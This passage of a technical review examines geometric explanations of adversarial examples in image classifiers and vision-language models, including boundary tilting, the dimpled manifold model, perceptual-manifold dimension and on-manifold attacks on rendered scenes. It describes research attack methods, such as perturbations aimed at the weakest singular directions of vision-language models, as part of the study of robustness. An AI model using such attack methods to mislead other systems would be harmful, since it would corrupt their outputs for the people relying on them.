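The limit per coordinate recovers more slowly because 999 tiny weights still add up. Smaller initial weights have a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and no decay, the two distances are 0.99 and 0.20.

Adversarial training works differently, because an attacked training example has non-zero values in the other 999 coordinates, so the loss depends on their weights. The example's score is 2 minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and gradient descent can raise that score by shrinking any unused weight.

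The example also fails to explain why the same change can fool separately trained networks. Take a second classifier with the same w₁ and its own random values for the unused weights. The change of length 0.53 that brings the first classifier's score to zero lowers the second one's score only from 2 to about 1.43, almost entirely through x₁. The random parts of the two weight vectors are unrelated, so the effects of changing the other inputs nearly cancel. But many of the adversarial digits that Szegedy and colleagues made for one network also fooled a second one trained on different digits. Leftover random weights can explain why each network is fragile, but not why separately trained networks share so many errors.

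### Tilted boundaries and spare dimensions

The decision boundary of a linear classifier is the flat surface where the score is zero. In the example, the best boundary crosses the data line at a right angle, and the unused weights tilt it. The angle θ between the weight vector and the data line satisfies cos θ = 2/3.74, so θ is about 58 degrees. If a data point is 1.0 from the boundary along the data line, its shortest distance to the boundary is only cos θ. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the boundary becomes nearly parallel to the data line and this shortest distance shrinks towards zero, while accuracy on the data stays perfect.

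Tanay and Griffin proposed this mechanism in 2016 and called it boundary tilting. They measured the tilt against a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each example to the class whose average is closest. They proved that a linear classifier can become arbitrarily fragile with no change in accuracy. They presented boundary tilting as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many small changes add up because there are many inputs. Having many inputs doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. A classifier with 1,000 inputs and zero weight on 999 of them has no adversarial example closer than 1.0. Tanay and Griffin also found that the strength of the adversarial examples depended on the amount of regularisation, such as weight decay, and regarded the strongest ones as a symptom of overfitting.

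In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extended the argument to curved data manifolds. They stressed the role of codimension, the number of independent directions leading off the manifold. When it is high, a boundary that classifies the manifold well may still misclassify points beside it. They also argued that adversarial training covers the manifold's neighbourhood inefficiently. At best, it teaches the model the right label within ε of each training image, while robustness requires the right label within ε of the entire manifold.

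A volume calculation for a flat surface shows how large the shortfall can be. If the surface has k dimensions and volume V in a space of n dimensions, and n is large, one ball fills at most a share of about

(2π/n)^(k/2) · ε^k / V

of the neighbourhood. For k = 10, doubling n while keeping everything else fixed multiplies the number of balls needed by 2⁵ = 32.

However, measuring the balls' coverage by volume exaggerates the problem for a defender. Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that a natural image lies on the surface, 0.1 from the nearest training image. The ball around the training image covers any step from the natural image at a right angle to the surface, up to a length of √(0.25 − 0.01) ≈ 0.49. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of the neighbourhood's volume lies in the shell between 0.49 and 0.5, so the ball misses nearly all of the volume there but only the last 2% of the attacker's range.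 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves proved that adversarial training in balls is robust when the training data sample the surface densely enough, though whether real image collections are that dense is an empirical question.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Neural networks are not linear, so the argument about unused weights needs a separate proof for them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, supplied one for a small network with d inputs and m hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The network adds up the results:

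N(x) = sum over i of uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

The sign of N(x) gives the class. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, and each output weight uᵢ stays at +1/√m or −1/√m. The training data lie in a flat (d − ℓ)-dimensional subspace through the origin, so ℓ is the codimension.

Gradient descent changes a unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. The part of wᵢ at a right angle to the data therefore keeps its initial value, as in the linear example. Melamed and colleagues used this to bound the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. At a data point where k of the m units are active, and with the usual initial weights of standard deviation 1/√d, the length of the gradient's normal part lies, with high probability, between

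√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md).

If inputs have 784 coordinates, the data lie in a 28-dimensional subspace, and half the network's units are active, then the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length between 0.49 and 0.98. If the output is 2 and the network behaves linearly near the input, a step of length about 2 to 4 perpendicular to the subspace can change the answer. By comparison, an input whose coordinates each have size 1 has length 28.

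A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because units switch on and off along the way. A further theorem constructs one. For an input with a positive output, add up the normal parts of the weights of all units with negative uᵢ, and subtract those of all units with positive uᵢ. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a step in this direction raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive one. The output falls and eventually changes sign. The same direction works for every input with a positive output, and its opposite works for the rest. Only the length of the step depends on the input, and it is at most

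8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where x₀ is the input and k′ counts the active units whose output weight opposes the current answer.

This theorem gives useful numbers only for inputs with very many coordinates. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units in the 784-coordinate example. With an output of 2 and a quarter of the units active and opposed, the bound on the step is about 92, more than three times the length of the input. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient bounds do not need it.

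According to the theory, smaller initial weights and weight decay should both help. The normal gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights, so reducing that standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the gradient to 1/√d, or 0.036 in the same example. Weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the normal gradient by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay.

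Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets, random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors before training, then attacked 200 points. With smaller initial weights, attacks had to move points further to reach the decision boundary, both when they were unrestricted and when they were restricted to directions perpendicular to the data subspace. Attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This is good causal evidence, since the researchers changed only the suspected cause and the network became more robust only where the theory predicts. However, they had constructed both datasets to lie exactly in a small subspace.

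Natural images only come close to lying in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. For MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153 of 784. The remaining directions hold a little variance, so training does change the weights along them.

### Directions that training reaches slowly

Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data hardly vary. For a linear model with squared loss, the error in the weight along a direction with variance v is multiplied by 1 − ηv at each step, where η is the learning rate. A direction with 10,000 times less variance therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn.

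*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* uses this slowness to explain adversarial vulnerability. It treats high-variance features as on-manifold and low-variance features as off-manifold. If the high-variance features cannot separate the classes, robustness depends on the low-variance ones, and the model is vulnerable if training stops before it has learned them. The weights on these informative low-variance features should therefore grow to their proper values, whereas weights on inputs that are always zero carry no information and should shrink away.

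Natural images still differ along a low-variance direction, so a small enough step along it can end at another natural image. An "off-manifold" error in this sense therefore need not be off-distribution.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) notes that techniques that reduce the dimension of the data have not made networks as robust as expected. This counts against the simplest geometric account, in which unused dimensions are the whole problem. If that account were right, removing those dimensions before training would solve the problem, as discarding the last 999 coordinates does in the linear example.

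### The dimpled manifold model

In the linear example, the boundary ends up near the data because training does not adjust some weights. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training moves the boundary there. In their illustration, natural images form a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue training examples arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. When they trained a network on such data, the boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the colours.

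Their account divides training into two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves towards the sheet. Suppose that it starts well above the sheet in some region and that everything below it counts as blue. The blue examples there are already correct and exert no pull, while the red ones pull the boundary down. Where it starts below the sheet, the blue examples pull it up. Either way, the pressure is towards the data.
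2. In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary bends to pass on the correct side of each cluster. The network makes its confidence change steeply in the vertical direction, so a shallow dimple is enough, and shallow dimples need only gentle bends.

An attacker then only has to push an image vertically through a shallow dimple. This explains why adversarial perturbations are so small and why they look like noise, since the vertical direction is perpendicular to the direction of the other class's images. The network assigns vast regions of unnatural images beyond the boundary to the other class. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled images from those regions, which in effect thickens the sheet and makes the dimples deeper. Deeper dimples need sharper bends, and the boundary may then miss small clusters. On this account, that is why robust networks are harder to train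 and tend to be less accurate.

Training can use the vertical direction in this picture because every example in the cube has a height of 0.5, so the gradient for the weights on height is generally not zero. In the theorem for two-layer networks, the data's subspace passes through the origin, so the examples' coordinates in the directions perpendicular to it are all zero, and training cannot use those directions.

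Both phases are visible in one- and two-dimensional data. When Shamir and colleagues plotted the boundary of a two-layer network during training, it first approached the data and then bent around the labels. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50, a standard deep image classifier. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits a clinging phase, but the distance was already small before training began, and a falling distance does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the images.

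#### Attacks along the surface and away from it

The main evidence from real images comes from attacks that may move only along the image manifold or only perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They slightly changed each number in an image's code, decoded the result, and treated the resulting changes in the image as the tangent directions at that image. At each step, the attack computed the gradient and moved along only its tangent part or only its normal part, stopping when the label changed. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations, from *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, and adds a comparison with chance in the last row.

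| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Normal directions only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Tangent directions only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Tangent length ÷ unrestricted length | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Same ratio if the gradient pointed in a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

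Banning tangent directions barely lengthens the perturbation an attacker needs, while banning normal directions makes it about four to six times longer. The result would be reversed if the decision boundary met the image manifold at a right angle. These networks therefore respond strongly to changes that lead away from the approximated manifold.

The last row bears on the stronger claim that training favours normal directions. Near an image, a network is roughly linear, so the ratio of a tangent attack's length to an unrestricted attack's length is about the ratio of the whole gradient's length to that of its tangent part. For a gradient in a random direction, this ratio is about √(n/k), where n is the number of input dimensions and k is the dimension of the manifold. The ratio exceeds this value only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the gradient has a larger tangent part than a random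 direction would. The number of normal directions therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two attacks, as expected from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument, whether or not training favours those directions.

Shamir and colleagues also measured the angle of the perturbations by dividing the length of each unrestricted perturbation by the length of its tangent part. The ratio averaged 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet. Only CIFAR-10 exceeds the random value. They acknowledged that a ratio indicates a preference for normal directions only if it is above that value, and suggested that MNIST falls short because even a linear classifier can handle it. They also reported that the tangent part produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the network's scores. These percentages are not fully independent of the length ratios. If a perturbation follows the gradient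 of a roughly linear network, the tangent part's share of the change must equal one divided by the square of the ratio, which gives 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%.

The autoencoders' reconstructions were also coarse compared with the size of the attacks. The average distance between a test image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image was about 26 times as far from its reconstruction as from its adversarial version, and an ImageNet image about 260 times as far. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had learned only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about the direction of the perturbations, but it can't show that an attacked image lies off the natural distribution while the original lies on it.

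Tangent perturbations of an 8 began to open its loops and turn it into a 2, and those of a plane gave it the colours and shorter wings of a bird. Normal perturbations looked like faint noise around the object. This suggests that the tangent directions captured at least some of the content that people see, though the ImageNet perturbations were too small to make a visible difference. Because tangent perturbations can change this content, a long enough one may change the true label, and then the network's new answer is no longer an error. Some of the tangent lengths in the table may therefore not belong to adversarial examples.

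#### Criticism and open problems

In a June 2021 YouTube video, machine-learning reviewer Yannic Kilcher disagreed with Shamir and colleagues' paper, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. He also published replication code and discussed an alternative called the "Stretchy Feature Model". The paper itself discusses a rival account in which adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues regard this account as complementary to their own and associate non-robust features with the normal directions.

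They name transfer between networks as the main open problem, and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it. If every network's boundary runs close to the same surface, all the networks should be fragile in directions perpendicular to it. But there are thousands of these directions, and a shared surface does not by itself explain why different networks respond to the same ones. The model has no agreed mechanism for this yet.

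### Robust networks and readable gradients

The geometric account predicts that if a network resists attack, its gradient points along the data manifold. A small change u to an image x changes the output of a network f by about ∇f(x)·u, where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. If the output hardly responds to any u normal to the manifold, the gradient must have almost no normal part. In the linear example, the unused weights' share of the weight vector's squared length falls from 71% before weight decay to 0.6% after 3,000 steps, so the gradient then points almost exactly along the data.

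Researchers had already noticed that the gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like static when displayed as an image, while the gradient of a robust one, such as an adversarially trained network, shows recognisable outlines and parts of objects. In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attributed this to off-manifold robustness, meaning that a model responds less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. They proved that this property makes gradients lie approximately on the manifold, and that the best possible classifier for a distribution has it. They also confirmed off-manifold robustness in networks made robust by adversarial training, by a penalty on large gradients, and by averaging predictions over random noise.

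They measured how meaningful a gradient looks by comparing it with the gradients of a generative model. The similarity rose with off-manifold robustness, but only up to a point. They distinguished three levels of robustness. When robustness is weak, the network still responds too much to changes perpendicular to the manifold. In the middle range, the network is close to the best possible classifier. When robustness is excessive, the network also stops responding to changes along the manifold, and its accuracy suffers.

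*The Dimpled Manifold Model* makes a similar prediction, since deeper dimples weaken the normal part of the gradient and leave the tangent part relatively larger. The agreement supports the view that adversarial training works largely by removing sensitivity to normal directions. It doesn't show that every adversarial example lies off the manifold, because a network that no longer responds to changes in those directions can still misclassify images on the manifold, and an attacker would then look for errors there.

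### Weakly transmitted directions in vision-language models

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar geometry in three much larger models that answer questions about images: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Many layers in these models multiply a list of numbers by a weight matrix. Each matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, and scales each one by its own factor, called a singular value. The part of an input that lies along a direction with a singular value near zero almost disappears at that layer.

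For each token (one of the pieces into which the model divides its input), the researchers measured how much of the internal representation's squared length fell in the ten weakest singular directions. They then attacked 100 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just over one step out of 255. They designed the attack only to make the internal representations differ from the originals, not to target particular singular directions. Even so, in some layers of the models' feed-forward blocks, the share in the ten weakest directions rose, while the share in the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. This did not happen in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

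The researchers then built an attack that deliberately pushes representations towards the weakest directions. They measured how similar in meaning the model's description of an attacked image was to its description of the original. Compared with the best rival attack, the new one lowered this similarity by a further 7.9% to 19.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, by up to 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5, and by up to 0.8% for Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5-VL, aiming at the weakest directions did much more damage than aiming at the strongest.

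Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say Qwen2.5-VL has larger losses because it has the highest proportion of near-zero directions, but their counts don't support this. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 24.9% of the layers they counted in Qwen2.5-VL and in 27.7% of those in LLaVA-1.5. The counts also show only whether a layer has at least one near-zero direction, not how many it has.

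The proposed mechanism differs from the one in the linear example, where an unused direction does harm because the classifier gives it too much weight. Here the attack moves a representation into directions that the layer nearly erases, so less of the image's content reaches the next layer. These directions depend only on the model's weights, whereas the off-distribution view concerns the data. The measurements show that an image's representation lies more in these directions after the attack than before, but they don't show whether the representations of other natural images do so just as much.

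## How much of image space does a network assign to one class?

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model describe a network's behaviour close to natural images, but a classifier also has to label the rest of image space, which is far larger. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched there for images that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with near certainty. They started from random pixel values, changed some of them at random, and kept any image that raised the network's confidence in a class. In fewer than 50 rounds, a network trained on MNIST was at least 99.99% confident that patches of static were particular digits. The search was less successful against an ImageNet network, where after 20,000 rounds it reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes and the median confidence was 21.59%. Images built from regular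 patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Retraining the digit network to put such images in a class of their own did not help, because the search soon found new images that fooled it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Pixel values have limits, which restrict how far an image can be from that data, but networks are also commonly confident about meaningless images within those limits. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a simple search that still fools classifiers with almost empty images. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs heavily while preserving the network's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the network still labelled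 all the altered images correctly, while a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for people, labelled only about 49% correctly. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy.

### Perceptual manifolds

These searches prove that networks confidently assign classes to nonsense images, but they don't measure how many such images there are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network's probability for that class is above a threshold (0.9 for CIFAR-10). To sample the "truck" set, for example, they started from images of random pixel values between 0 and 1 and used the usual step-by-step attack to raise the probability of "truck" until it reached the threshold.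 The attack could change each pixel by any amount within that range.

From up to a million images sampled in this way, they estimated the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the images vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions in which they vary independently (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

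participation ratio = (sum of the λᵢ)² / (sum of the λᵢ²).

The effective number of directions in which images vary is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. With variances of 4, 1, 1 and 0, it is 6²/18 = 2. This is less than three, the number of directions with any variance, because one direction has most of the variance. Four equal variances would give four.

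The other estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours among the samples, dividing the larger by the smaller. On a surface with d dimensions, the share of images with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so half the ratios should be below 1.41 if d is 2 and below 1.035 if d is 20. The formula assumes that the samples cover the surface densely, which takes exponentially more samples as d grows. With too few samples, the neighbours are far apart and the edges of the set distort the distances, which makes the estimate too low. The estimates for networks kept rising as the number of samples grew to a million, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

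| Images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| Accepted by CLIP for one caption | 150,528 | about 135,000 |

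The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension is about 24 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 150 for the most robust networks. For CLIP, a caption of random letters gave about the same participation ratio as "a photo of a bedroom", and the images sampled for both captions looked like noise.

On these figures, nearly all the images that a standard network classifies as trucks with high confidence lie off the data distribution. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the participation ratio does not measure volume. The sets for a standard network's ten CIFAR-10 classes have an average participation ratio of about 3,060, yet no image can belong to two of them, because a network cannot give two classes probabilities above 0.9 for the same image.

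A set can have full dimension and lie close to almost every image while filling almost none of the space. A simpler example is the set of all images whose 3,072 values lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Its participation ratio is 3,072, and a random image is typically only about 0.5 from the set in Euclidean distance. Yet the set fills only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the space, or about one part in 10¹⁴¹.

### From dimension to distance

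For an attacker, distance matters more than volume. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in so many directions must pass close to any image, so a search that starts from a frog soon finds something the network calls a truck. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, with its centre at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

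(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For a ball, R is just the radius. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second covers the distance by which the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions.

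The table works out the formula for CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072.

| Dimension of the ellipsoid | Squared distance, R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 23 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 509 | 509 |
| 250 | 500 | 470 | 470 |
| 3,060 | 468 | 160 | 2 |

An attack that changes every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of about 3.0, so it could reach the ellipsoid only in the bottom right-hand case. The ellipsoid must be very wide as well as high-dimensional to be within reach, because with a radius of 1, going from 20 dimensions to 3,060 shortens the squared distance by only 8%.

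### The test on 18 networks

If the account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images should lie further from them. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracy. The average squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Both patterns also held for ImageNet networks, with a threshold of 0.8.

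A distance of 600 exceeds the toy model's maximum for CIFAR-10, which is 3,072/6 = 512 even if the set is a single point. One reason may be that the search measures the distance to whatever point it reaches, which need not be the nearest. The sampled images also tend towards extreme pixel values, whereas the formula puts the centre of the set at a random point.

Nearly all the sampled images look like noise. The exceptions come from a few low-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, people can recognise some of the sampled horses, dogs and deer, whose classes have participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 60.04%, they can recognise some dogs and horses, with ratios of 307 and 289. In a network with 43.21%, they can't recognise any of the images, and the ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. That network is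 a problem for the claim that robustness requires a dimension closer to that of human concepts, because it withstands far more attacks than a standard network even though its "frog" set has nearly the full dimension.

Even when the sampled images have low dimension, they can vary in different ways from natural images. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the two sets of images. Even for the most robust networks, these directions were only slightly better aligned than chance.

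*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) compared robust networks with people more directly. The study used a generative model to make 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Seventeen other robust models gave the same label as a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were designed to make classifiers disagree.

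### Does the dimension come from the network or the noise?

The samples start as random noise, which itself varies equally in every direction. If the search hardly changes them, their participation ratio will be that of the noise, whatever the shape of the network's set. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation that allows a check:

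1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / number of samples + 1 / number of coordinates + 1 / true dimension.

For pure noise the last term is negligible, so a million noise images should score about 3,063 with 3,072 coordinates and about 130,800 with 150,528. These scores almost exactly match those of the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The variances of these networks' samples also cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 variance of uniform noise.

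The distances support the same conclusion. For standard networks, the search barely moves an image, whether it starts from noise or from a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues searched for "truck" from photographs of other classes and found distances that were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. They compared the two starting points only by distance. But if the photographs barely move, the resulting images must have nearly the same participation ratio as the photographs, around 10, even though the network confidently labels them trucks. The set of images labeled "truck" then appears to have about 10 dimensions when the search starts from photographs and about 3,060 when it starts from noise.

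A blogger repeated the procedure with images of a single colour and reported a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. A colour has three values, so the starting images alone would give a participation ratio of about 3. The blogger also objected to using natural images as a stand-in for human perception, because people still recognise a cat when noise surrounds it. Adding such noise raised both estimates to about 250, the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks. These results are informal, but they agree with the calculation above.

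Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had already used a method that does not rely on noise. They took a randomly oriented flat slice of image space through a training image of another class, and searched only within that slice for an image to which the network gave the target class a probability of at least 50%. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. Similarly, the smaller the slice that reliably meets a set, the higher the set's dimension. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts each class above 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space. This is better evidence that the sets are extensive, although the method as defined does not limit how far the search may go from the starting image, and Hein and colleagues showed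 that networks of this type tend to become confident far from the data.

However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. The two results can both be true, because corruptions are not attacks and the slices measure dimension differently. But together they make it hard to argue that high dimension is itself harmful.

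Another, simpler possible explanation for the correlation across the 18 networks is that robustness causes both the longer search distance and the lower dimension. Small changes have little effect on a robust network, so a search that starts from noise must travel further to reach a probability of 0.9, and it replaces more of the noise with structure on the way. The fixed threshold adds to the effect because robust networks are generally less confident. On ImageNet, they give correctly classified images a probability of 60% to 70%, compared with 85% or more for standard networks. Salvatore and colleagues didn't train any network specifically to have a lower dimension. If doing so raised robust accuracy, that would be much stronger evidence that dimension is the cause.

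The distances also don't explain the errors that robust networks still make. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy misclassifies almost 29% of attacked images, although the attack moves each image by a squared distance of at most about 3.0. In the most robust networks, the search for an image that the network confidently labels a truck moves a squared distance of hundreds. An attack succeeds if any wrong label ranks first, whatever its probability, so these errors can occur far from every region where the network is confident.

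Salvatore and colleagues regard off-manifold adversarial examples as a natural consequence of their account. The codimension argument also leads to such examples, but Salvatore and colleagues say their account covers examples on the manifold too. If the set of images classified as "truck" passes close to every image, it could contain some natural images of frogs. Their samples cannot show whether it does, because a search that starts from noise almost never reaches an image that looks natural. Finding such frogs requires a search that stays among natural images.

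## Do image classifiers also fail inside the data distribution?

To stay among natural images, a search has to change something other than pixels. Suppose that a program g draws an image from a list of settings z. The attacker can change the settings and let the program redraw the image:

max over ζ of L(f(g(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η,

where ζ is the change to the settings and η limits its size. Every image the search considers is then one that g can draw. If g is a renderer that also drew the training images, all of them lie on the data manifold.

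### Letters from a renderer

Stutz and colleagues used their letter renderer to measure how far ordinary attacks move images off the manifold. They attacked 1,000 test letters, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each attacked image, they then looked for the closest image that the renderer could draw of the same letter in the same typeface, and almost always found the original. The distance from an attacked image to the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of its perturbation, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

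A random perturbation would produce nearly the same result. With the letter and typeface fixed, the renderer has only six settings, while each image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would move the image off the manifold by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The measurement confirms that attacked letters lie off the manifold, but not that attacks tend to push images off it more than random perturbations do.

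When Stutz and colleagues searched over the renderer's settings instead, they also found errors, though with much more difficulty. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. As the training set grew, test error fell and the on-manifold search succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary pixel attack stayed about the same.

More data thus removes on-manifold errors but not pixel errors. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, the kind that a test set measures. The pixel errors are more like those of the linear classifier with 999 unused inputs, where more data of the same kind doesn't change the weights that cause the errors.

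Training on the errors from the on-manifold search also raised accuracy on ordinary test letters, especially when there were few training images. But when trained on pixel attacks, the network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same test accuracy as with ordinary training.

### Scenes with a known camera and known lights

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, applied the same idea to three-dimensional objects. Each scene shows an object from one of 11 categories, with a plain surface and a constant background, lit by one to four lights. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each light. The researchers drew these numbers at random from fixed ranges, rendered about half a million training images, and made the test images the same way.

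Their search varies the camera or the lights within the same ranges. It uses an evolutionary method, which repeatedly tries many nearby settings and keeps the ones that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. They avoided gradients because an earlier study of concentric spheres had found that gradient searches miss on-manifold errors in fewer than about 60 dimensions. That may be one reason Stutz and colleagues found such errors hard to reach, since their gradient search on letters had only six settings to vary.

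The table gives each network's accuracy on random scenes and the share of correctly classified scenes for which the search found an error nearby. The last three networks are transformers.

| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Camera search succeeds | Light search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
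| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

For the first ResNet18, the successful camera changes averaged 1.83% of the permitted range. This is strong evidence that errors exist inside a known distribution, close to correctly classified images. But the networks are not very accurate. ResNet18 misclassifies one random scene in four, and Madan and colleagues found that such errors are spread across the camera settings without a clear pattern. It is therefore unsurprising that most correctly classified scenes have an error nearby. The camera search succeeds least against the most accurate network and most against the three least accurate ones, which fits the link with generalisation in the letter experiments.

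Another doubt is that the labels come from the 3D model, so a wrong answer counts as an error even when a person could not recognise the object from that angle.

Madan and colleagues also attacked networks that classified artificial points with more than 99% accuracy. The points' coordinates all lay between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Until the training set became very large, the search still found an error inside these ranges for nearly every correctly classified point. Going from 20 to 100 coordinates raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 coordinates, even 10 million training points were not enough.

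These errors lay near the edge of a class's range. Points there have the same density as any others in the range, so they are inside the distribution by definition, but a random sample may almost never contain one. For example, the average of 100 coordinates drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so a point whose coordinates average 5 is more than eight standard deviations from the expected value of zero. Adversarial examples could therefore be too improbable to appear in test sets, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, even if they lie inside the distribution. This explanation is less plausible for the rendered scenes, because the camera search changes at most ten settings, and only slightly.

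Chance in training also affects how often the search succeeds. Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network for points with 20 coordinates, changing either the training data or the random starting weights. The search succeeded for 8% of points with newly drawn data and 99% with new starting weights. Unused inputs cannot explain this, because the training data vary in every coordinate.

### Curves with a computable label

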